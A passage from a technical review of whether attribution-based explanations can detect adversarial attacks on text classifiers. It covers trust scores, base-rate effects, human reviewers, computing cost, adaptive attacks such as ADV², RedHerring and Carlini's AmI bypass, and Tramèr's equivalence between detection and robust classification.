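where *R* is the stability of the attribution under small random noise and *F* is its fidelity. Both weights are 0.5 by default. The researchers tested the score on 253 records of food security in Madagascar, each with 83 features, and not on text.

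Weighting stability and fidelity equally treats a loss of 0.1 in either as equally important and lets a gain in one offset a loss in the other. Using the combined score to flag wrong predictions also assumes that both measures fall when a prediction is wrong. But attacks often raise fidelity, and they may also raise stability if one altered word dominates the attribution.

The published fidelity formula adds a further problem. With $x_{\setminus k}$ for the input without its top *k* features, it is essentially

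$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|}.$$

The paper describes a high value as a sign that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but the formula gives a high value when the prediction hardly moves. In the running example, removing "awful" from the original review lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.90, and removing "awufl" from the misspelt review lowers it from 0.97 to 0.10. Suppose the explanation's stability is 0.80 for the original review and 0.95 for the misspelt one.

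| Review and predicted label | Stability | Trust score, formula as published | Trust score, fidelity as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... severely awful", negative | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| "... severely awufl", positive | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

The published formula for fidelity ranks the two reviews correctly because it measures whether the prediction stays the same when its main evidence is removed, much as the method of Jha and colleagues does. Under the paper's own description of fidelity, which differs from the formula, the wrong prediction would get more than twice the trust of the right one.

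Very confident models caused problems for both parts of the score, fidelity and stability. For XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, fidelity stayed at about 0.62 whether the researchers masked 3 features or 82. SHAP also gave every feature a score of zero on some records, so the researchers added a tiny constant to each score to make the stability calculation possible. XGBoost with SHAP then had the highest stability of any combination, 0.978, but an explanation can be perfectly stable even if it assigns no importance to any feature.

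Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that no setting of the weights is right for every purpose, and they use the score to audit explanations, not to find wrong predictions. A service that wants to find wrong predictions could learn the weights from predictions labelled right or wrong, as Ye and Durrett's calibrator does. It could also include confidence as an input and test whether adding stability and fidelity works better than confidence alone.

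### A test for confident errors

The second premise of the argument is that manipulation still changes explanation measures among high-confidence predictions. The third is that the change is large enough to use at a tolerable false-alarm rate. One experiment could test both:

1. Calibrate the classifier, so that a confidence of 0.9 has a comparable meaning for every model tested.
2. Keep only predictions with a confidence above 0.9, for benign and adversarial texts alike.
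3. Set the detector's threshold on separate benign texts so that it flags, say, 1% of them.
4. Measure the share of confidently wrong predictions it flags, using attacks that were absent from its training data and texts whose correct label people have confirmed.
5. Compare this share with that of a plain confidence threshold set to the same false-alarm rate.

Failed attacks and ordinary errors should have their own results, to show whether the detector recognises manipulation or unreliable predictions.

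Several studies meet some of these conditions.

| Study | Uses attributions | Target | Results for high confidence | False-alarm rate | Compared with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | No | Manipulation | Yes, attacks at 0.9 or above | Fixed at 10% | Yes |
| Tuck and Verma | Yes | Manipulation | No | Not fixed | No |
| Ye and Durrett | Yes | Wrong answers | No | Varies with coverage | Yes |
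| Nguyen Tung and colleagues | Yes | Unsound reasons | For confidence only | 3% to 6% | Yes |

The study by Yin and colleagues is closest in design, but their detector, ADDMU, uses the classifier's uncertainty instead of attributions. Their results also show that a plain confidence threshold can be hard to beat. On news topics, it already caught most of TextFooler's high-confidence attacks. Tuck and Verma report the most detailed results for word masking, but they used balanced test sets and left out failed attacks.

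Measuring a low false-alarm rate also requires a large sample. If a detector flags 5 of 500 benign texts, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. For a service with 9,900 benign texts, that range means about 30 to 230 false alarms.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve is correct. On a test set with equal numbers of manipulated and benign texts, the same detector would be 90% accurate, and nine in ten of its alarms would be correct.

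With *π* for the share of texts that are manipulated, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The next table keeps the detection rate at 90%. This is generous, because a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks.

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
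|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Detecting manipulated text can do little to reduce a classifier's overall error rate when most of its errors are on benign text. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are manipulated and all of them fool the classifier, which also mislabels 5% of the benign texts. It then makes 595 wrong predictions, only 100 of them caused by attacks. Consider a detector that flags 90% of manipulated texts and 10% of benign ones. If it flags mislabeled benign texts no more often than other benign texts, withholding every flagged prediction removes 90 adversarial errors and about 50 ordinary ones. Coverage falls to 89%, but the error rate among the remaining predictions only falls from 6.0% to 5.1%. The detector may still be worth having if adversarial errors do far more harm than ordinary ones.

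### What human reviewers add

Services often send flagged texts to people, but people are not very good at recognising manipulated text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports a survey of 378 adults who read short reviews, some of them altered by one of nine word-level attacks. The readers judged 60.3% of the altered reviews to be computer-altered, but also 21.4% of the originals. They were most suspicious of texts that were hard to understand. When they suspected an altered review, they identified 45% of the changed words.

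Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, found a smaller difference when they asked people to rate film reviews from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). Readers gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the adversarial reviews and 17% of the originals. Among the adversarial reviews, the rate was 35% for BAE, 30% for a misspelling attack, and 21% for both TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Many readers may have dismissed the misspellings as ordinary typos.

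Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from which ratings count as suspicion. If any rating above 1 counts, Tonni and colleagues' readers suspected 71% of adversarial reviews, more than in the larger survey, but also 61% of originals. Warning readers didn't help either. When the researchers told a new group that most of the texts were altered, the share rated 4 or 5 rose to 31% for adversarial reviews and 26% for originals. A reviewer who knows that a detector has flagged a text may become more suspicious in the same way.

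Asking reviewers for the right label may work better. In the larger survey, readers gave the original label to 71.9% of altered reviews and 88.8% of unaltered ones. The table applies these rates to the 90 correct alarms and 990 false alarms from the example. This assumes that reviewers do as well on flagged texts as on the texts in the studies, and that the classifier labelled all 990 benign texts correctly.

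| Reviewer's question | Attacks confirmed | Benign texts still flagged | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it altered? (rates from Tonni and colleagues) | 24 | 168 | 13% |
| Was it altered? (rates from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*) | 54 | 212 | 20% |
| Does the classifier's label look wrong? | 65 | 111 | 37% |

Asking about the label confirms more attacks and leaves fewer false alarms. It also addresses whether the label is correct, which matters most for moderation. Some missed attacks may not be errors, because altering a text can change its correct label. Readers gave texts altered by BAE their original label only 55% of the time.

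Showing reviewers the explanation might help them notice faults in a classifier, but probably not in a single prediction. Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto (2022), in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, showed people four film reviews with LIME explanations and asked whether they would recommend the classifier. People were less willing to recommend it when every explanation wrongly treated "recommend" as a negative word than when the faults were random. They were also more likely to cite the highlighted words as their reason. A reviewer who sees the explanation for only one flagged prediction cannot notice a repeated error like this.

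### The cost of computing explanations

Explaining every text can make a service too slow. On a laptop, TOKI with LIME took 98 to 159 seconds per prediction for transformer classifiers, mostly because LIME ran the classifier on 5,000 altered versions of each text. At that speed, 10,000 texts would take 11 to 18 days. Building the keyword lists for the six classifiers in the mixed set took 13 days, though a developer has to do this only once per classifier. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but each explanation would still require thousands of classifier runs.

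Gradient scores reduced the time to about two seconds per prediction but caused many more false alarms. With them, TOKI rejected half of the well-reasoned predictions about mental health and 62% of those about hateful posts, compared with 6% and 4% with LIME. A service can save time more safely by explaining only its confident predictions, since it already sends the others to a person.

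## Attackers who target the detector or the explanation

Most of the detection rates given so far come from attacks designed to fool only the classifier. The argument's fourth premise is that an adaptive attacker, who also tries to evade the detector, cannot easily remove the warning.

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) points out that an attacker can change a model's label and its explanation together, or change either one alone. Against a text classifier whose explanations serve as a check, an attacker might have three aims:

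- Make a wrong prediction look well explained, so that a check on the explanation finds nothing odd.
- Make a correct prediction look manipulated, so that the detector raises false alarms and people stop trusting it.
- Hide the altered words from the attribution, so that someone who suspects an attack looks at the wrong part of the text.

### Wrong predictions with normal explanations

The first thorough test of the first aim used images. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) presented ADV², an attack that slightly changes an image to produce both a wrong label and an attribution map of the attacker's choice. They assumed the attacker had full access to the classifier and the explanation method. For each of two classifiers, they took 1,000 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and tested the attack against four explanation methods.

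ADV² produced the chosen wrong label for 96% to 100% of the images, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. An ordinary attack succeeded every time, so controlling the explanation as well lowered the success rate by at most four percentage points. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after an ordinary attack was 0.21 with one explanation method and 0.29 with another. With ADV², the overlap was 0.65 and 0.93, so the explanations of its wrong predictions looked much like those of the original images.

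Zhang and colleagues also added a separate detector, which simplifies an image and checks whether the prediction changes. In its best setting, the detector caught 99% of the ADV² images. When they adapted the attack to this detector, the rate fell to 3%, and the attribution maps stayed as close to the originals as before. In the least successful case, adapting the attack lowered the detection rate from 75% to 52%.

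The researchers suspect that ADV² works because an explanation describes only part of what a classifier does, so an attacker can change one without the other. They propose checking several explanation methods at once, since an attack tuned to one method often failed to fool the others. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, instead explain many noisy copies of an input and combine the scores near the median. They report that this helps against attacks that preserve the explanation, including adaptive ones. For text, the noise would have to be synonyms or other edits, which can change explanations even without an attack.

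A newer attack does the same to classifiers of time series, such as sensor readings. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports one test in which an ordinary attack succeeded 84.6% of the time and the new one 84.8%. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the original explanation was 0.26 after the ordinary attack and 0.85 after the new one.

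A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no equivalent of the image attacks for text classifiers, though one may exist. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) uses explanations to choose which words to replace, but doesn't aim to control the explanation. TextExplanationFooler and XAIFooler change the explanation but keep the label. The image results don't establish whether the same kind of attack would work on text, where an attacker has fewer possible edits.

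However, an attacker may not need a special method for text. Some ordinary attacks will by chance produce texts like "The cast is charming but the film is awufl", where the attribution for the wrong label highlights a sensible word, "charming". The attacker only has to pick these texts out. How many attempts this takes depends on what share of adversarial texts have normal explanations, which nobody appears to have measured.

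### Detectors and repeated attempts

An early detector called AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) shows how much an attacker can gain by trying again. It protects a face-recognition network by using explanations to find the neurons that respond to features people understand, such as eyes, noses and mouths. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) describes how AmI strengthens these neurons, weakens the others, and flags an image if the prediction changes. Like TOKI's check on words, AmI assumes that a sound prediction rests on features that make sense to a person.

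Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that the AmI detector is not robust. He created high-confidence adversarial images for the original network without using any information about AmI. If AmI flagged an image, he tried again with another randomly chosen wrong label. He eventually succeeded with every image, so AmI's detection rate was 0%, below its false-alarm rate of 9.9%.

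The median number of attempts was 25. If every attempt was equally likely to succeed, each had about a 3% chance, so AmI would have caught about 97% of individual attempts. A detector can therefore catch nearly all individual texts and still fail against a persistent attacker. The next table gives the chance that at least one text gets through if attempts are independent.

| Detection rate per text | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts |
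|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 93% |
| 97% | 3% | 26% | 53% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 22% |

Repeated attempts on the same text are rarely independent, so the true figures could be higher or lower. A service can limit how often someone posts, but the limit doesn't help if the attacker can test texts on a private copy of the system.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) partly defends AmI, finding that it is very sensitive to its settings but still works against Carlini's attack when they are changed. This result covers only one attack, and an attacker who knew the new settings could adapt to them. Carlini expected an attack designed for AmI to be much more efficient than his.

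Earlier detectors had failed in a similar way to AmI. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) showed that ten detectors could be bypassed and concluded that the properties these detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. If the same is true of attribution scores, the differences in scores between benign and attacked texts may reflect how existing attacks search for edits, and an attack that searches differently could remove them.

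*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) provides some direct evidence for text. It presents RS&V, which replaces random words with synonyms several times and flags a text if the majority label differs from the original one. The researchers tested it on news texts against an attacker with access to the detector. RS&V remained effective, but FGWS, which looks for rare words, did poorly, probably because the attacker could choose common replacements. The researchers suggest that RS&V's randomness makes it harder to search for a text that passes. This is encouraging for checks based on stability, but randomized defences are known to be hard to test, and a stronger attack might average out the randomness.

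### Correct predictions that set off the alarm

An attacker can also make the detector useless without fooling the classifier. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a website where a classifier screens posts, a detector checks them for manipulation, and a moderator reviews whatever the detector flags. The attack adds words that trigger the detector while the classifier still gives the right label. If this happens often enough, moderators may start ignoring the alarms or the company may switch the detector off, which would let ordinary attacks work again.

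Rusert tested RedHerring on four datasets with the detectors FGWS, WDR and UAPAD. WDR is the closest of the three to an attribution check, and UAPAD checks whether a fixed disturbance changes the label. The attacker could query the classifier and the detector and see their scores. The table shows the percentage of texts each detector flagged before and after the attack, calculated from the published accuracies and averaged over three classifiers.

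| Dataset | WDR: before | WDR: after | FGWS: before | FGWS: after | UAPAD: before | UAPAD: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 13 | 39 | 17 | 65 | 13 | 58 |
| IMDB film reviews | 14 | 34 | 11 | 82 | 23 | 44 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 34 | 88 | 16 | 86 | 25 | 74 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 37 | 92 | 26 | 85 | 33 | 74 |

The detectors' accuracy on these texts fell by 20 to 71 points, depending on the dataset and detector. The classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points on average, because the attack rejects any word that would cause an error. Short texts were the most vulnerable. In one film review, changing "largely without stickiness" to "largely without any stickiness" triggered WDR.

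Even before the attack, the detectors flagged 11% to 37% of unaltered texts, which is far too many for a service where attacks are rare. On SST-2, WDR would flag more than 3,600 of 9,900 benign texts.

Someone did alter the RedHerring texts, so the detector's alarms are false only for a service that wants to find wrong predictions. Rusert showed three people each text with the classifier's and detector's labels, and asked whether the text had been modified to trick the classifier. Their majority verdict matched the detector's on 41% of RedHerring texts, 67% of texts altered by the PWWS synonym attack and 87% of unaltered texts. This supports the claim that the attack undermines trust, though the study used only 40 texts of each kind and the three people agreed with one another only moderately.

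Training the detector on examples of the attack helped little. Rusert retrained WDR on RedHerring texts and repeated the attack on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. WDR's accuracy was 12% to 16%, compared with 3% to 11% before retraining.

An attacker could pursue the same aim by targeting explanations. *eXIAA* (2025) describes an image attack that disrupts the explanation without significantly changing the prediction, and suggests extending it to text. Under such an attack, a service that treats unstable or implausible explanations as a warning would withhold correct predictions.

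### A confidence check that misses confident errors

Rusert proposes a simple defence that cancels the detector's alarm when the classifier's confidence is above a chosen level. Ordinary attacks tend to lower confidence, while RedHerring leaves it fairly high. On AG's News, a level of about 0.9 gave the best balance. With FGWS as the detector, the share of RedHerring texts flagged fell from 65% to 17%, while the share of successful PWWS attacks caught fell only from 97% to 89%.

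The defence fails completely on confidently wrong predictions. With *p* for the classifier's confidence and *C* for the chosen level, the system raises an alarm only if

$$\text{the detector flags the text} \quad\text{and}\quad p \le C.$$

At a level of 0.9, the rule misses every error with a confidence above 0.9, however certain the detector is. It also can't catch any text that a plain confidence threshold of 0.9 would miss, so the detector is useful only for cancelling some of that threshold's false alarms.

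The defence did well in Rusert's test because most of the errors PWWS caused had a confidence below 0.9. Attackers can cause errors with higher confidence, as Yin and colleagues did. Raising the defence's threshold to 0.99 would catch some of these errors but also restore some of the false alarms RedHerring causes.

An attacker who wants false alarms could also adapt by adding words that lower the classifier's confidence without changing its label. In two of Rusert's five published examples, confidence in the correct label was already below 0.9, at 0.83 and 0.58, so the defence would not have overturned those alarms.

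### Hiding the altered words

Even if a service knows that a text has been manipulated, the attribution may not show which words the attacker changed. An attacker could choose replacement words that change the label but get low attribution scores. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) proves a limit on how well this can work for one kind of classifier.

The classifier hides most of a text's words at random, labels what is left, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Wang and Jia's experiments on sentiment and news hid 80% of the words each time. EnsembleSHAP scores each word by how often the versions that include it vote for the winning label. With *d* for the number of words, *z* for a randomly shortened version, *h(z)* for its label and $\hat y$ for the winner, the score of word *i* is

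$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,P\big(h(z) = \hat y \mid i \in z\big).$$

The scores add up to the winning class's share of the vote. They also rank words in the same order as SHAP values would for this voting classifier.

The guarantee is that if an attacker changes the winning label by changing at most *T* words, at least *D* of those words are among the *e* words with the highest scores. This holds because a changed word can affect only the votes of versions that contain it. To change the result, the attacker has to change enough of those votes, which raises the changed words' scores for the new label.

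In the simplest case, each version keeps only one word, so each word has one vote. Suppose "film", "severely" and "awful" vote negative and "The" and "was" vote positive. The review is then negative by three votes to two. To flip the result, an attacker who may change one word must turn a negative vote into a positive one, for example by misspelling "awful". The three words that now vote positive, "The", "was" and "awufl", each score 0.2, and the other two score 0. A list of the top three words must therefore include the altered one. If the attacker may change two words, the second can be a decoy that keeps its negative vote and scores 0, so the guarantee covers only one of the two.

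In Wang and Jia's text experiments, the share of altered words guaranteed to appear in the list of top words fell as the attacker changed more words and rose as the list grew longer. They also tested the method on images, using small square patches instead of words and a list of the top 5%. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the list was certain to include on average 96% of altered patches when the attacker could change one patch and 84% when the attacker could change five. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 90% and 64%.

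Once the votes were collected, computing the scores took about 0.03 seconds per text, and computing the guarantee took less than 0.4 seconds. But collecting the votes requires running the classifier 1,000 times for each text, and the guarantees used 10,000 runs. Hiding so much of the input can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where each version kept only 5% of the patches, the voting classifier correctly classified 72% of unaltered images.

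A guarantee that the list includes altered words does not mean that the prediction is right. Every text has a list of top words, whether or not anyone has changed it. In the example, an untouched review with three positive votes and two negative ones would have the same pattern of scores. The classifier may also have mislabelled the original text, in which case an attack could correct the error. Calculating *D* also requires the votes on the original text, which a service doesn't have if it receives only the altered version. A developer can use *D* to measure how well a system would expose altered words on test data, but not to clear an incoming text.

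The limit on altered words also excludes paraphrases in practice. The paraphrase "This was a truly dreadful movie" shares only "was" with the original review. When nearly every word has changed, a reviewer learns very little from a list that contains altered words.

Wang and Jia's fidelity results may be more useful for detection than the guarantee. They removed the top 10% of words from each of 200 texts per dataset and recorded how often the label changed.

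| Dataset | Unaltered texts | Texts altered by TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 36.5% | 68.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | 60.0% | 98.0% |
| AG's News | 17.5% | 90.5% |

Fidelity was higher on attacked texts, as in the experiments by Crothers and colleagues. A service that flagged every change of label would catch about nine in ten attacked news texts, but its false-alarm rate would be 17.5% on news and 60% on long film reviews. TextFooler isn't designed to produce high confidence or hide its edits, so these figures don't show how well the check would work against confident errors or an adaptive attacker.

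### Why strong detection implies strong classification

Detecting an attack seems easier than classifying the text correctly despite it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference is smaller than it looks. He treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust up to a distance *ε* if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. If a detector fails this test on a share *β* of inputs, one can build from it an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that fails on at most the same share for attacks up to half the distance:

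$$R_{\text{detector}}(\varepsilon) = \beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_{\text{classifier}}(\varepsilon/2) \le \beta.$$

For text, distance could be the number of swapped words. Suppose a detector is robust on a review against any four swaps, and an attacker has swapped two words. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered review. If it accepts the text, use its label.
2. If it rejects the text, search all versions within two swaps for one that it accepts, and use that version's label.

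The search always succeeds because the original review is two swaps away from the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any version the search finds is at most two swaps from the altered review, and so at most four from the original. The detector never accepts a text within four swaps of the original with a wrong label, so the new classifier is right. Error-correcting codes follow the same logic, since a code that can detect four errors can correct two.

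The proof requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going from one text to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Counting swapped words satisfies it, but many scores for similarity of meaning do not. The allowed swaps must also preserve the correct label. For example, "The film was awful" and "The film was great" differ by one word but have opposite labels, and a detector can't reject either without rejecting a legitimate review.

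The construction also allows an unlimited search, which makes it impractical for images. Tramèr argues that this matters little because researchers know of no way to use extra computing power when classifying an input to make classifiers more robust. The search may be feasible for short texts. If each word has ten fixed synonyms, a five-word text has only 1,051 versions within two swaps, including the original, while a 200-word review has about two million.

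Tramèr used the result to check published claims about 14 image detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack, while the best existing classifier reached 30% at the same distance. An attribution-based detector by Jha and colleagues was one of the two exceptions, but only because its claim implied an accuracy of at least 30%, well below the 55% that an existing robust classifier already reached. Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

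The same check is possible for text. If a classifier has an error rate of 5% and its detector misses 10% of attacks and flags 10% of benign texts, the system handles at least 75% of texts safely. If that held for every attack of up to four swaps, it would imply a classifier with at least 75% accuracy against every attack of up to two swaps. A detection rate measured on TextFooler and a few similar attacks can't support a claim about every attack, because it doesn't cover texts that those attacks never try.

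Tramèr's result doesn't rule out good detectors, and later theory doesn't settle whether a given task has one. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that every learnable classification task has a strong attack, a strong defence, or both. The attack fools all much weaker defenders, who cannot tell its inputs from natural ones. The defence either answers correctly or notices the attack, whatever a much weaker attacker tries. "Much weaker" means having less than about the square root of the other side's computing resources, so the theorem doesn't cover evenly matched attackers and defenders. It also doesn't establish which of the two exists for a particular task, such as classifying film reviews.
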